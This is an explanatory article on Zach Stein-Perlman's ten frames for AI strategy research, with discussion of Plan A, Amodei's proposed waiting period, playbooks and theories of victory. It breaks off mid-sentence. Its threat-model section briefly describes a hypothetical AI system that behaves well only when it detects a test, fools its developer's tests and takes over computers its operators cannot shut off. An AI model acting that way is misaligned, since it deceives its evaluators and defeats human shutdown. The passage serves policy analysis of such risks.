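# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Framing AI strategy": ten ways to structure AI strategy research

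## The essay and what it means by a frame

*Framing AI strategy* (2023) is an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman on how to do research that helps the development of artificial intelligence go better. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run future of AI, published it on 6 February 2023. It also appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where many people who work on AI risk share and debate research. The essay is for people who already do AI strategy research, and it describes ten "frames", or ways of approaching that research. The sections overlap but can be read separately, and Stein-Perlman advises readers to focus on the ones that "aren't already in your toolbox of approaches to strategy".

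### Strategy, AI strategy and frames

Stein-Perlman uses "strategy" to mean research that informs interventions toward some goal. A plan, which is what the word means in everyday speech, is only one thing such research may produce. For a city that wants fewer road deaths, strategy would include finding out which junctions are the most dangerous and whether cameras or narrower lanes would slow drivers more, but not installing the cameras.

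AI strategy is the same activity, based on the premise that AI is important and aimed at making AI go better. A study of whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run (the computation, on large numbers of chips, that produces an AI model) would count. So would a forecast of when AI will match human abilities, because a footnote includes forecasting and the research side of governance in the term. The term excludes carrying out interventions, raising money for them and bringing new people into the field, which the essay treats as complements to strategy. The essay doesn't define "better". Its lists of possible actions mostly concern alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend, though some address deliberate misuse.

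Stein-Perlman defines an analytic frame as a conceptual orientation that makes some aspects of an issue stand out. It includes cues about what a researcher needs to understand, how to approach the issue, which goals and responsibilities to take on, what role to adopt, and what to ignore. Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model. A researcher who thinks in threat models will ask what steps could lead from the release to disaster, and where someone could interrupt them. A colleague who looks for affordances will ask what precaution the company's staff would gladly adopt if someone suggested it. Even if they agree on all the facts, they will read different documents and talk to different people, and each will miss things the other sees.

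The essay also uses "frame" in a second sense. The seventh item on its list, "memes and frames", is about how officials, engineers or the public interpret AI, for instance as a matter of national security. A researcher studies these frames and may try to change them, whereas the ten analytic frames are ones the researcher uses to structure the research.

### The ten frames

In the essay's order, they are:

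1. **Make a plan**: identify the actors whose behavior might change, then work out what they should do and how to get them to do it.
2. **Affordances**: find good actions that an actor would be happy to take but would not think of unprompted.
3. **Intermediate goals**: settle on aims more specific than "make AI go better", so that people know what to work toward.
4. **Threat modeling**: build a causal account of how a particular harm would come about, and look in it for places to intervene.
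5. **Theories of victory**: picture futures that go well, then look for ways to push the real world toward them.
6. **Tactics and policy development**: take a goal as given and work out how to achieve it in the messy real world.
7. **Memes and frames**: find ideas and attitudes that would improve decisions if they spread, and learn how to spread them.
8. **Exploration, world-modeling and forecasting**: get clearer about important questions, even without a goal, actor or intervention in mind.
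9. **Nearcasting**: answer strategic questions on the assumption that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's.
10. **Leverage**: decide which possible futures, and which moments within them, most repay effort.

Stein-Perlman describes some of these frames as comprehensive approaches to strategy and others as components of it or prompts for thinking about one aspect, but does not say which are which. Making a plan looks like a comprehensive approach, since it takes a researcher from a list of actors to a way of changing what they do. Leverage looks like a prompt, because a researcher who uses it learns which futures deserve attention but still has to study them. One project may also use several frames in sequence. A good account of a threat can yield intermediate goals, which can then suggest policies.

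Most of the essay is about method. The exceptions are the section on affordances, which lists kinds of action open to states and AI companies, and the section on leverage, which begins to explain how to weigh possible futures against each other.

Stein-Perlman labels the essay's "epistemic status", a line in which LessWrong writers tell readers how far to trust a text, as "exploratory, brainstormy". The essay does not try to classify the frames systematically, compare them, or argue which ones the field should use more, though Stein-Perlman says each of these would be reasonable for someone to do. Nothing suggests that the list is in ranked order. Stein-Perlman expects that a similar essay on AI governance would overlap heavily with this one, but does not know whether one on technical AI safety would make sense.

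The literature behind the frames was also thin. Stein-Perlman knew of no great public source on intermediate goals, theories of victory, or memes and frames, and of no other public write-up on leverage. Those are four of the ten frames, and the gap fits grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser's 2021 complaint that the field lacked strategic clarity. In early 2023, some of these approaches probably existed mainly as habits of thought within a small community, so the essay is partly an attempt to write them down.

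### A classification from outside the essay

The essay drew little attention on the EA Forum. An archive of Stein-Perlman's posts there shows that it scored 16 points, while a list of favorite research he posted five months later scored 81. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who was working on a classification of the whole field, did use the essay.

*Advanced AI governance* (Maas 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, sorts research into three lines of work. Problem-clarifying research covers what form advanced AI will take and when, who will build it, what could go wrong, and what we can learn from earlier technologies. Option-identifying research covers who can act, what tools (or "levers") each of these actors has, and how other people might influence the use of those tools. Prescriptive research recommends priorities, rules of thumb for writing good regulation, and concrete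 policies such as licenses for AI developers or a pause in development.

The two works have a limited connection. Maas cites the essay once, in a footnote to a passage about scenarios of successful AI policy. The citation is loose, since the essay explains how to reason from such scenarios but doesn't set one out. Maas also cites the lists of state and company actions on the AI Impacts wiki, and thanks Stein-Perlman for commenting on the draft and suggesting one lever, company policies that make it possible to slow or pause research on more capable systems. None of this shows that the three-part scheme came from the essay. Stein-Perlman had already listed an earlier work by Maas as related reading.

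Maas did not sort the ten frames, but most of them have an obvious counterpart in the review. Threat modeling belongs with problem-clarifying research, which has a section on threat models. Exploration belongs there too, since forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive take up much of that part. Affordances belong with the identification of options, a part whose title includes the word. Tactics and policy development fit the prescriptive part. Intermediate goals and theories of victory fit it slightly less well, but they belong there because Maas's discussion of priorities covers accounts of how near-term actions connect to long-term ends.

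The remaining four fit badly, for different reasons:

- Making a plan runs through the second and third parts. Its steps (find the actors, ask what they could do, ask how to move them) closely match Maas's sequence of actors, levers and pathways to influence, but the plan that comes out at the end is a prescription.
- Memes and frames turn up in two places. Maas lists the shaping of narratives and analogies among the ways to influence decisions, then comes back to memes under theories of change, where one of the accounts, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, has people devise good memes, make them credible and spread them to decision-makers.
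- Nearcasting appears by name in the prescriptive part, as a way of describing near-term success. Yet it is an assumption about the setting, and a researcher can make it while clarifying a problem or listing options just as well.
- Leverage has no real home. Maas's section on priorities is about which actors to approach and which levers to use, whereas leverage is first of all about which possible future to prepare for.

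The misfits all arise because a literature review sorts finished work by what it produces, while a frame is a way of starting research. Two researchers who start from quite different places may produce the same policy proposal, and a decision about where to direct one's effort may never become a publication that a reviewer could classify.

It is therefore more useful to compare the frames by where the researcher starts, and the sections below follow that order. Some frames start from actors and what they might do. These are plans, affordances, policies and messages. Intermediate goals, threat models and theories of victory start from outcomes to reach or avoid. Exploration, nearcasting and leverage start from possible futures. This grouping is neither Stein-Perlman's nor Maas's, and one frame fits it imperfectly. The tactics and policy development frame formally starts with a goal, and is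 grouped with the actors only because nearly all the work lies in finding out what governments and companies can be brought to do.

### The follow-up comment

Stein-Perlman supports a division by starting point in a comment beneath the essay, last updated on 23 May 2023. He observes that a researcher who begins with goals, such as "slow China", ends up with a different taxonomy from one who begins with levers, such as "immigration policy". The first researcher asks how a given actor could achieve a given goal, while the second asks how the actor could best use an ability it already has. He advises trying both, since each approach may turn up actions that the other misses.

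The rest of the comment mainly lists further sources, including some for all four frames on which the essay had found little. For intermediate goals, Stein-Perlman added a survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities. For leverage, he added two pieces, one of them still a draft, on how to divide effort between different possible futures. For theories of victory, he added Maas's work on strategic perspectives, and for memes and frames, marked "maybe", an essay by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky on spreading messages about AI. Under a fifth heading, affordances, he listed a draft of Maas's section on levers, a general work by Eugene Bardach on the things governments do, and an example credited to Alex Gray. The example is that AI companies are unlikely to invent a windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits widely, but can adopt one fairly easily once somebody has worked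 it out.

Stein-Perlman left room in the comment for new analytic frames but added none. A rewritten essay would probably also discuss "object-level frames or strategic perspectives", with Maas's work as the illustration. These are ways of seeing AI itself, whereas the original ten are ways of organizing research about it. For example, seeing AI development as a race between great powers emphasizes rivalry and speed over the shared interest in safety. Stein-Perlman thinks such a perspective can be useful even if it is false, or not the kind of thing that could be true. This is a lower standard than most research has to meet, and it leaves open how anyone would recognize a misleading perspective.

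### What makes the research good

In July 2023 Stein-Perlman approached research method by looking at finished work instead. AI Impacts' *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* (2023) lists seven pieces and invites other researchers to make their own lists and ask what makes the entries good. Stein-Perlman noticed that most of the seven tried to answer a very important question directly. Stein-Perlman would also have been very enthusiastic about most of the proposals beforehand, rather than doubting the topics and being surprised by the results.

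The entries show what "directly" means. One is a survey by GovAI, a research center for AI governance, which asked 92 experts what companies building highly capable AI should do. Fifty-one replied, and on average they agreed with all 50 proposed practices. Another is a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for checking, through the chips used, that large training runs follow agreed rules. A third, by Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. His model's median estimate was three years. Stein-Perlman valued the first two less for new knowledge than for the groundwork they lay in helping carry ideas to governments and perhaps to companies.

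The first lesson is sound but incomplete guidance. Three questions on the list are each called "perhaps the most important question in AI strategy": what AI companies should do, how to verify that they follow rules on training, and which intermediate goals to pursue. A researcher told to aim at the most important question still has to choose among them. The evidence is also slight, as Stein-Perlman partly concedes, because these are one reader's favorites from what that reader had chosen to read, and some had not yet been read closely. The second lesson also depends on judging a proposal after its results are known.

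Maas's review, then still forthcoming, is the exception. Stein-Perlman attached no important question to it and was unsure why it appealed so much, but thought the section on levers might have helped in seeing AI governance "from the perspective of levers". Frames give this kind of help, which a test based on important questions does not measure.

Stein-Perlman's work then moved from method to application. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) launched an unfunded one-person website that collected actions AI companies could take to improve safety and evaluated several companies against them. By March 2026 Stein-Perlman was writing about grantmaking. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) advised a newcomer that most value comes from finding or creating outstanding projects rather than sorting borderline ones. By September Stein-Perlman's LessWrong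 profile read "prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", meaning research on where donors who care about the far future should give.

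## Starting from actors: plans, affordances, policies and messages

Four of the frames start from actors. The relevant actors Stein-Perlman lists are AI companies (which he calls labs), states (especially the United States), technical standards bodies, suppliers of computing power, and the communities already concerned about AI risk.

### Plans and playbooks

To make a plan, a researcher picks out actors who might be open to influence and asks four questions about them:

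1. What could they do?
2. What would it be good for them to do?
3. What are their incentives?
4. What would cause them to act better?

A researcher can also start from an important decision and ask how to affect it. Someone with an unusual ability should start from that ability. Stein-Perlman compares this to having a magical superpower. The person should first ask what the power does best, because it would be a waste to do strategy as usual and then apply the power to the resulting goals.

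Stein-Perlman judges a plan by whether trying to implement it would, in expectation, improve important decisions. A plan that would work perfectly if everyone followed it is therefore poor if nobody will listen, and a plan that fails may still have been good if the attempt pushed governments toward better choices.

A recent example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a long scenario that its forecasters call "Plan A" because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains how this would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them all to data centers that each side's auditors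 can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they stop at roughly the level of top human geniuses and use those systems to work on alignment for years before going further.

Plan A answers the first two questions in detail. It also answers the third for China, which would benefit from an enforced tie because it shares some of America's fears and is behind in the race. It leaves a gap on the fourth, because it assumes that America makes only good choices and so doesn't explain what would cause the most important actor to act better. Alexander replies that big political changes happen in crises and favor whoever has a plausible plan ready. He also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wants readers to demand that politicians do at least as well as the plan. If either hope comes true, Plan A could pass Stein-Perlman's test even if no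 one signs the deal.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody games out how to implement them. Dave Friedman applies the same scrutiny to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He objects that it treats Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others as side issues, although they would bargain hard over technology, security guarantees and their own sovereignty. Starting from actors is a good way to expose missing steps between an actor and an outcome, but it invites this kind of mistake because an actor given a minor role at the start tends to keep it.

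A plan can also make it easy to overlook futures it was not written for. Readers of Astral Codex Ten asked how Plan A should change if AI progress stalled. Stein-Perlman addresses this problem with a playbook, a rule that takes observations about the world and returns a plan. Eli Lifland, another of Plan A's authors, gives a small example in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

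Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, offer a fuller playbook. They compare three strategies:

- **Cooperative Development** uses national and international regulation to keep trustworthy developers ahead and to spread defensive technology.
- **Strategic Advantage** has the United States or a group of allies nationalize AI development, in law or in practice, and race to build aligned AI first.
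- **Global Moratorium** slows or stops frontier development everywhere to buy time.

The choice depends mainly on how hard alignment is and on how soon AI can fully replace a human remote worker. In outline, their preferences are:

| Alignment | About 2027 | Within 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Perhaps Moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
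| Moderate | Perhaps Moratorium | Strategic Advantage or Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight; in some cases Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Martin and colleagues assume that the reader has no prior leaning toward any of the three and that all are feasible in principle, though they think a moratorium is the hardest to achieve. They also base these preferences on how easily a government could change course: cooperation leaves both other options open, but an arms race is very hard to call off, so a government that chose Strategic Advantage by mistake might be unable to follow the playbook any further.

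A deeper difficulty in using the table is that Stein-Perlman defines a playbook in terms of observations, and nobody can directly observe how hard alignment is. Martin and colleagues themselves warn that it may be difficult to tell real alignment from a deceptive imitation. A government could therefore misjudge which row it is in and might discover the error only after acting.

Commenting on a draft of Stein-Perlman's essay, Lifland advised researchers to write for one particular person, not just a kind of actor. He argued that this makes the goal more concrete, that what helps one person often helps others, and that the researcher can ask that person whether the work was informative and then revise it. Stein-Perlman agreed for someone who acts optimally on the information they have. But he feared that most people act worse than their information allows, so informing them is not enough, and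 that they also misjudge what they most need to know. For example, an official might welcome a briefing on next month's hearing but see no need for one on the question that will matter in a year.

The two positions are compatible, because a named reader can reliably report whether a text was clear, but less reliably whether it was about the right thing. Plan A shows why readership matters. In the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one commenter said they had always struggled to see who such scenarios are for, and suspected that much of this one was too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

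### Affordances

Looking for affordances is a narrower task than planning. Stein-Perlman takes his definition from Alex Gray: affordances are "possible partial future actions" that someone could describe to the relevant actors, "such that they would take similar actions". Because the actions need only be "partial" and "similar", the researcher doesn't have to work out every detail, and the actor can adapt the idea.

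The case for looking for such actions rests on three premises: there are very good actions that nobody is taking, the relevant actors would be happy to take them, and those actors would not, by default, think of them or recognize their value. If all three hold, describing an action is enough to bring about something like it, which makes this an unusually easy way to change what a government or company does.

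Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends the third premise in a comment on the essay. She guesses that people overlook most of what they could do and notice mainly what they have seen others do. Her example from technology is the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting in California where scientists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. Afterward, "something like the Asilomar Conference" became an option for people in other fields. Gray's example of the windfall clause, which companies may copy but are unlikely to invent, is similar. Neither example shows how common such opportunities are, and Grace was explicitly reasoning from cases outside AI strategy.

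To help with the search, Stein-Perlman lists kinds of action that states and labs can take. States can compel people within their territory by regulating them, seizing property or nationalizing companies. They can fund research, acquire military or cyber capabilities, and support or attack people, companies and other states abroad. They can influence beliefs by releasing information or expressing attitudes that others will copy. They can also negotiate, sign treaties and set standards.

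Labs decide which systems to build and release, and whether to publish research that speeds up the whole field. They can reduce the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system aligned, or try to take it on. They can coordinate with one another, let outsiders audit them, merge, or commit to stop competing and help a rival. Internally, they can improve security and the attitudes of leaders and researchers, and write a plan for what to do with powerful AI. They can sway public opinion through demonstrations, and gather money, hardware, talent and trust. Stein-Perlman adds that it may be more useful to consider a narrower actor than "a lab", such as a lab with a substantial lead, or a broader one, such as all the major labs together.

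Stein-Perlman admits that the lists are limited, because an innovative affordance is by definition not yet part of the actor's behavior. States know that they can regulate and companies know that they can merge, so these entries fail the third premise. They are useful as headings to search under. For example, a windfall clause is a new item under the familiar heading of committing to share benefits. An action that fits no heading is harder to find this way, so Stein-Perlman wants readers to expand and reorganize the lists.

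Stein-Perlman's contrast between goals and levers suggests that where the search begins also matters. A researcher who starts from the goal of slowing China's AI progress will probably think of chip exports first, and will drop any idea that doesn't slow China. One who starts from immigration policy may notice that visas for AI researchers could draw talent away from China, bring more people into safety research and speed up American AI. Starting from a goal can produce actions that nobody yet has the power to take, while starting from a lever limits the search to existing powers but brings in side effects and goals that the first researcher never considered.

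### A waiting period for new models

A proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an idea is an affordance. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law with five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially.

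The actors are the legislators who would pass such a law, the agency that would set the wait, and the companies that would have to observe it. The companies have a strong reason to resist. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), the evaluator METR found that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. A company that waits alone gives up some of that speed while its rivals keep theirs. Anthropic had also just gone public, which exposed it to investors who want new models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

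Amodei thinks another incentive can offset this one. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", job candidates choose the company with the more responsible practices, and its competitors then copy those practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting dynamic but doubts the larger strategy. He argues that a leading company that competes on safety also competes on capability, and so draws its rivals into both races.

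Whether the proposal is an affordance depends on the actor. It barely counts as one for Anthropic, because nobody outside the company had to suggest the idea. Anthropic adopted something similar, a 14-day wait, as an experiment. For its competitors, the first premise may hold, but the second looks doubtful, because if they were happy to wait, there would be less need for a law. The third is also doubtful, since Lifland and his colleagues had already written about such delays. Cost seems a more likely obstacle than ignorance. Congress is the best candidate. A legislator who wants to restrain AI self-improvement might well not think of a waiting period but could easily understand one, and Lotz describes growing calls for restrictions in Washington.

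The "similar" waits also differ greatly in effect. Lifland's group modeled the recommended wait of 60 to 90 days on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In their median estimate, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait maintained over the same period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The distributions are very wide, but at the medians, the wait a company accepted voluntarily would produce roughly a quarter of the delay of the one its chief executive recommended for everyone.

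Looking for affordances is therefore a good way to find easy improvements that an actor has overlooked. It doesn't help much with actions that the actor understands but does not want to take, and a researcher who considers only ideas the actor would welcome may never consider those that require legislation.

### Tactics and policy development

For those, the researcher needs tactics and policy development, which means starting from a fixed goal and working out which routes to it are feasible and how to make them more likely. Someone looking for affordances for Anthropic might recommend better security, a merger or a public demonstration. If the goal is instead to prevent runaway self-improvement, the researcher can recommend only things that serve it, but can recommend them to anyone and rely on compulsion.

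Amodei's waiting period is a policy in this sense. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that self-improvement is a spectrum. It runs from using models to write code for filtering data, which AI companies have done for years, to a future model that might build its successor without any human understanding what it was doing. A law that banned "self-improvement" would have to separate the harmless uses from the dangerous ones. A waiting period mostly avoids that problem by limiting when a company may use a new model rather than what the company may use it for. Lawmakers would still have to define a "significantly" more capable model and decide what counts as enhancing the next one's capabilities.

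Lifland would pursue the same goal by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. He prefers this to blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgments. Lifland supports that power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but adds that liability is not enough on its own.

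Work at this level shows what an attractive idea still lacks before somebody can enforce it as a rule, but the goal itself gets little attention. Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about the goal. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, even a perfectly drafted waiting period is only a small part of what is needed.

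### Memes and frames

The last of these frames is about what actors believe and notice. A meme, as Stein-Perlman uses the word, can be agreement with a specific claim, a sense that some project is shameful or respectable, or a habit of paying attention to something. A good meme has to improve decisions and be feasible to spread, and these criteria can conflict. For example, Stein-Perlman suggests that the danger of people misusing AI may be easy to explain, but that spreading this idea may do less good than spreading ideas about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

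Stein-Perlman refers readers to the communication scholar Robert Entman for the "frames" in the name, which are the public's frames, not the researcher's. In *Framing* (1993), Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. In a speech that treats AI as a matter of national security, for example, the problem may become a rival's progress and the remedy a larger defense budget. Stein-Perlman uses the word more loosely. For him, a frame guides what people notice and how they make sense of it, whether or not it comes with a remedy. The two senses overlap, since Entman also finds frames in audiences and in the wider culture. But Entman wanted to clarify how framing works, whereas Stein-Perlman wants to know which frames are worth promoting.

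Different audiences may need different messages, mainly because different ideas are relevant to them. An idea about a particular action by the US government matters to officials but hardly at all to engineers. Ideas also spread differently in different groups. Stein-Perlman's last reason, a more troubling one, is that it may be best for different actors to hold different attitudes. He imagines that it might be good for machine learning researchers to find AI "totally terrifying" but bad for policymakers to do so.

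An obvious objection is that this puts effect ahead of accuracy, since neither of the two criteria for a good meme requires it to be true. Telling each group the facts that bear on its work is ordinary good communication, but if terror is the right response to AI, it is right for both groups. One can reply that attention and alarm are not strictly true or false, and that a researcher has to emphasize something. That justifies choosing what to emphasize, but not encouraging an attitude that the researcher thinks the evidence doesn't support.

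Plan A contains some milder examples. Alexander recounts on Astral Codex Ten that he was warned off the term "UBI" (universal basic income) in favor of "citizen's dividend". Plan A also leaves its discussion of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text, because its authors worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. The first is a change of wording, while the second makes the plan look less strange than it is, although anyone can read the full version in the supplements. But a message tailored to one audience rarely stays with that audience, and policymakers can read about both changes on Alexander's public blog.

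Stein-Perlman also suggests studying how to stifle harmful memes. One of his two examples is the idea that "powerful actors are incentivized to race for highly capable AI". This may be true, and Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Suppressing the idea would also hide the reason for having a law that binds every company.

The other is "we need a Manhattan Project for AI", after the American program that built the atomic bomb. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give a reason to think this slogan is harmful. They argue that if a state sought a monopoly on the most powerful AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and could respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking a monopoly, much as the threat of retaliation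 deters nuclear attack. But they still treat AI as a security matter, and their own program includes deterrence, keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists, and building up domestic chip production. A campaign against all talk of AI as a national security issue would therefore also suppress their argument against the slogan.

Not everyone thinks a state-led project is always a mistake. Martin and colleagues consider it the most dangerous of their three strategies, yet prefer it when alignment is fairly easy and powerful AI is less than five years away. Stein-Perlman's list of things states can do includes research projects on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo. The slogan may be harmful in most circumstances and right in a few, but people tend to drop such conditions as they spread an idea. Studying memes draws attention to the beliefs that make a policy possible or unthinkable, which researchers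 using the other three frames largely take for granted. But it can also lead a researcher to treat an open question as a matter of messaging and promote an answer before anyone has worked out whether it is correct.

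## Starting from outcomes: intermediate goals, threat models and theories of victory

Someone has to work out whether a policy would help before anyone promotes it. Intermediate goals, threat models and theories of victory are three ways to do this.

### Intermediate goals

Stein-Perlman defines an intermediate goal as one that is valuable because it promotes a final goal, such as a good future. Intermediate goals are often a matter of degree, such as gaining influence for an organization, but some are all-or-nothing, such as securing a treaty against risky AI development.

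This definition doesn't limit how specific a goal can be, so even hiring one security engineer would count, because it is valuable for the sake of something else. When Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, surveyed people in the field, it required an intermediate goal to be more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future.) Better security at AI companies would qualify, while hiring the engineer would be an intervention. This narrower definition suits funders, who need to know which kinds of work to support before anyone has proposed a project.

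In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021), who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, explains that his team's grants were held up because intermediate goals were hard to identify. Very few people shared the team's concern for the far future, so most of its grants went to people who did not. To fund them well, the team had to know which goals were worth pursuing, and it seldom did. It also struggled to pay outsiders to identify those goals, because it is hard to define a useful research project on that question for someone who doesn't think about the far future.

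After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress makes catastrophe more likely. A successful campaign to slow a careful company, for example, might gain time for safety research, but it could do more harm than good by handing the lead to a reckless rival. Muehlhauser did consider a few goals clearly worthwhile, including some lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe. Otherwise, he advised people to build skills and credibility that they could use once the right goals became clearer.

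Muehlhauser's evidence was mostly private conversations. He recognizes that experts can disagree even when some of them are right, but thinks the disagreement in this case reflects real ignorance.

The Rethink Priorities survey, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, gathered opinions more systematically. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 responded. They said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals and suggested others. They also described their own theories of victory and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Rethink Priorities shares its summary of the results only with people who request access, and it expects them to follow its rules for sharing the information. The public record therefore does not show whether the respondents agreed with one another more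 than Muehlhauser's contacts had.

A member of the survey team later regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Events since then had opened new policy opportunities, so readers might notice "odd omissions" from the list. The team member still thought it was a good overview for people who already knew the basics, and two training programs had put it on their reading lists. Even an up-to-date survey of this kind would only measure opinion about what to fund, and experts who share a mistaken assumption can agree on a harmful goal.

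Muehlhauser himself became more confident, and in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023) he proposed a dozen policy goals that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. Fist, Khan and colleagues continue the search for safe bets in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, where "low-regret" implies that the recommendations would do little harm if their assumptions proved wrong. But the AI Futures Project warns in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first and much less clear once somebody traces their effects through a scenario. Tracing those effects requires an account of how things could go wrong or how they could go right.

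### Threat models

For Stein-Perlman, a threat model should explain a risk well enough to show what countering it would take. A simple one might run as follows:

1. A company trains an AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test.
2. The company's tests fail to reveal this.
3. The company fears falling behind a rival, so it releases the system widely.
4. The system takes over computers that its operators cannot shut off.

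Each step suggests an intervention: better training, better tests, a rule about releases, or a reliable means of shutdown. If the harm requires all four steps, blocking any one of them is enough. But if thieves could steal the system before its release and run it themselves, a rule about releases wouldn't stop them. The researcher would then have to block each route separately or find a step that both share, such as the faulty training. A list of dangers would not show which routes an intervention leaves open or which steps they share.

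Technical safety researchers know far more about the first two steps than a strategist needs. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests an abstracted version that keeps the features relevant to strategy and treats the rest as a black box. A strategist needs to know whether any test can detect the system's deception, how long the test takes, and how much a company loses by waiting for the result, but not which part of training made the system deceptive. If a good test takes three months, getting every leading company to wait three months becomes an intermediate goal, and a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed becomes a way to reach it.

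The simplification is risky because a detail that looks irrelevant now may matter later. For example, if deception becomes harder to detect as models improve, three months may be too short for the next model, and a strategist who had kept only the three-month figure would not notice.

Threat modeling also doesn't protect against harms that nobody has modeled. Stein-Perlman mentions a related project of assessing all the threats in a class and prioritizing among them, but this still covers only the threats that somebody has thought of. The definition of "threat model" can narrow the search further. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, for instance, uses the term only for existential catastrophes and the immediate pathways to them, which leaves out lesser harms.

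Another problem with countering threats one at a time is that a measure against one may undermine measures against another, as Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock point out in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. For example, moving all advanced AI development into one heavily guarded government project would make theft harder but give a few officials control over the technology. Even someone who prevented every catastrophe on the list would still not know what kind of future to aim for.

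### Theories of victory

A researcher can start from futures that go well, which may require first defining "going well." Stein-Perlman also suggests comparing good futures with bad ones to see what separates them.

Stein-Perlman's own method is to look for necessary and sufficient conditions for victory, meaning conditions without which victory is impossible and with which it is guaranteed, and then to ask how to bring them about. The aim is to replace a vague goal with an equivalent one that is easier to act on. Neither of the essay's two examples is fully equivalent to the goal it replaces.

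**The alignment tax.** This example appears in the section on exploration, to illustrate a useful concept, but it works in the same way. Suppose victory means that AI systems are aligned. Stein-Perlman restates this as developers paying the alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system aligned. They will do so if the most they are willing to pay is greater than the tax. Say an aligned system costs $10 billion more than an unaligned one, and its developer would pay at most $6 billion extra. Technical research could bring the extra cost below $6 billion, or laws and public pressure could raise the developer's limit above $10 billion. The restatement shows how technical and political work contribute to the same end.

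Stein-Perlman's wording suggests that both changes are necessary, but in this case either would be enough. More seriously, a developer may be willing to pay the tax but not know how, or may pay it and get a system that only appears to be aligned. Counting the tax as unpaid until the system is aligned would preserve the equivalence, but it would make "paid" another word for "aligned" and obscure the hardest technical question by treating it as part of the tax.

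The condition must also hold for every developer whose system could cause a disaster, so it isn't enough for developers to be willing to pay on average. Alignment is also neither sufficient nor necessary for victory. A dictator might use an aligned system to seize permanent power, and a world that chose never to build dangerous AI could avoid disaster without paying the tax.

The other example, from a footnote to theories of victory, questions the common assumption that AI developers will naturally race. Stein-Perlman observes that, on some views, winning would be bad even for the winner, perhaps because the winner would lose control of the AI it had built. He guesses that labs that appreciate this risk should then not race, but that others will. Victory would therefore depend partly on whether labs appreciate the risk, and informing them could matter more than restraining them.

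A small calculation shows why this may not be enough. Suppose that two companies agree on the following:

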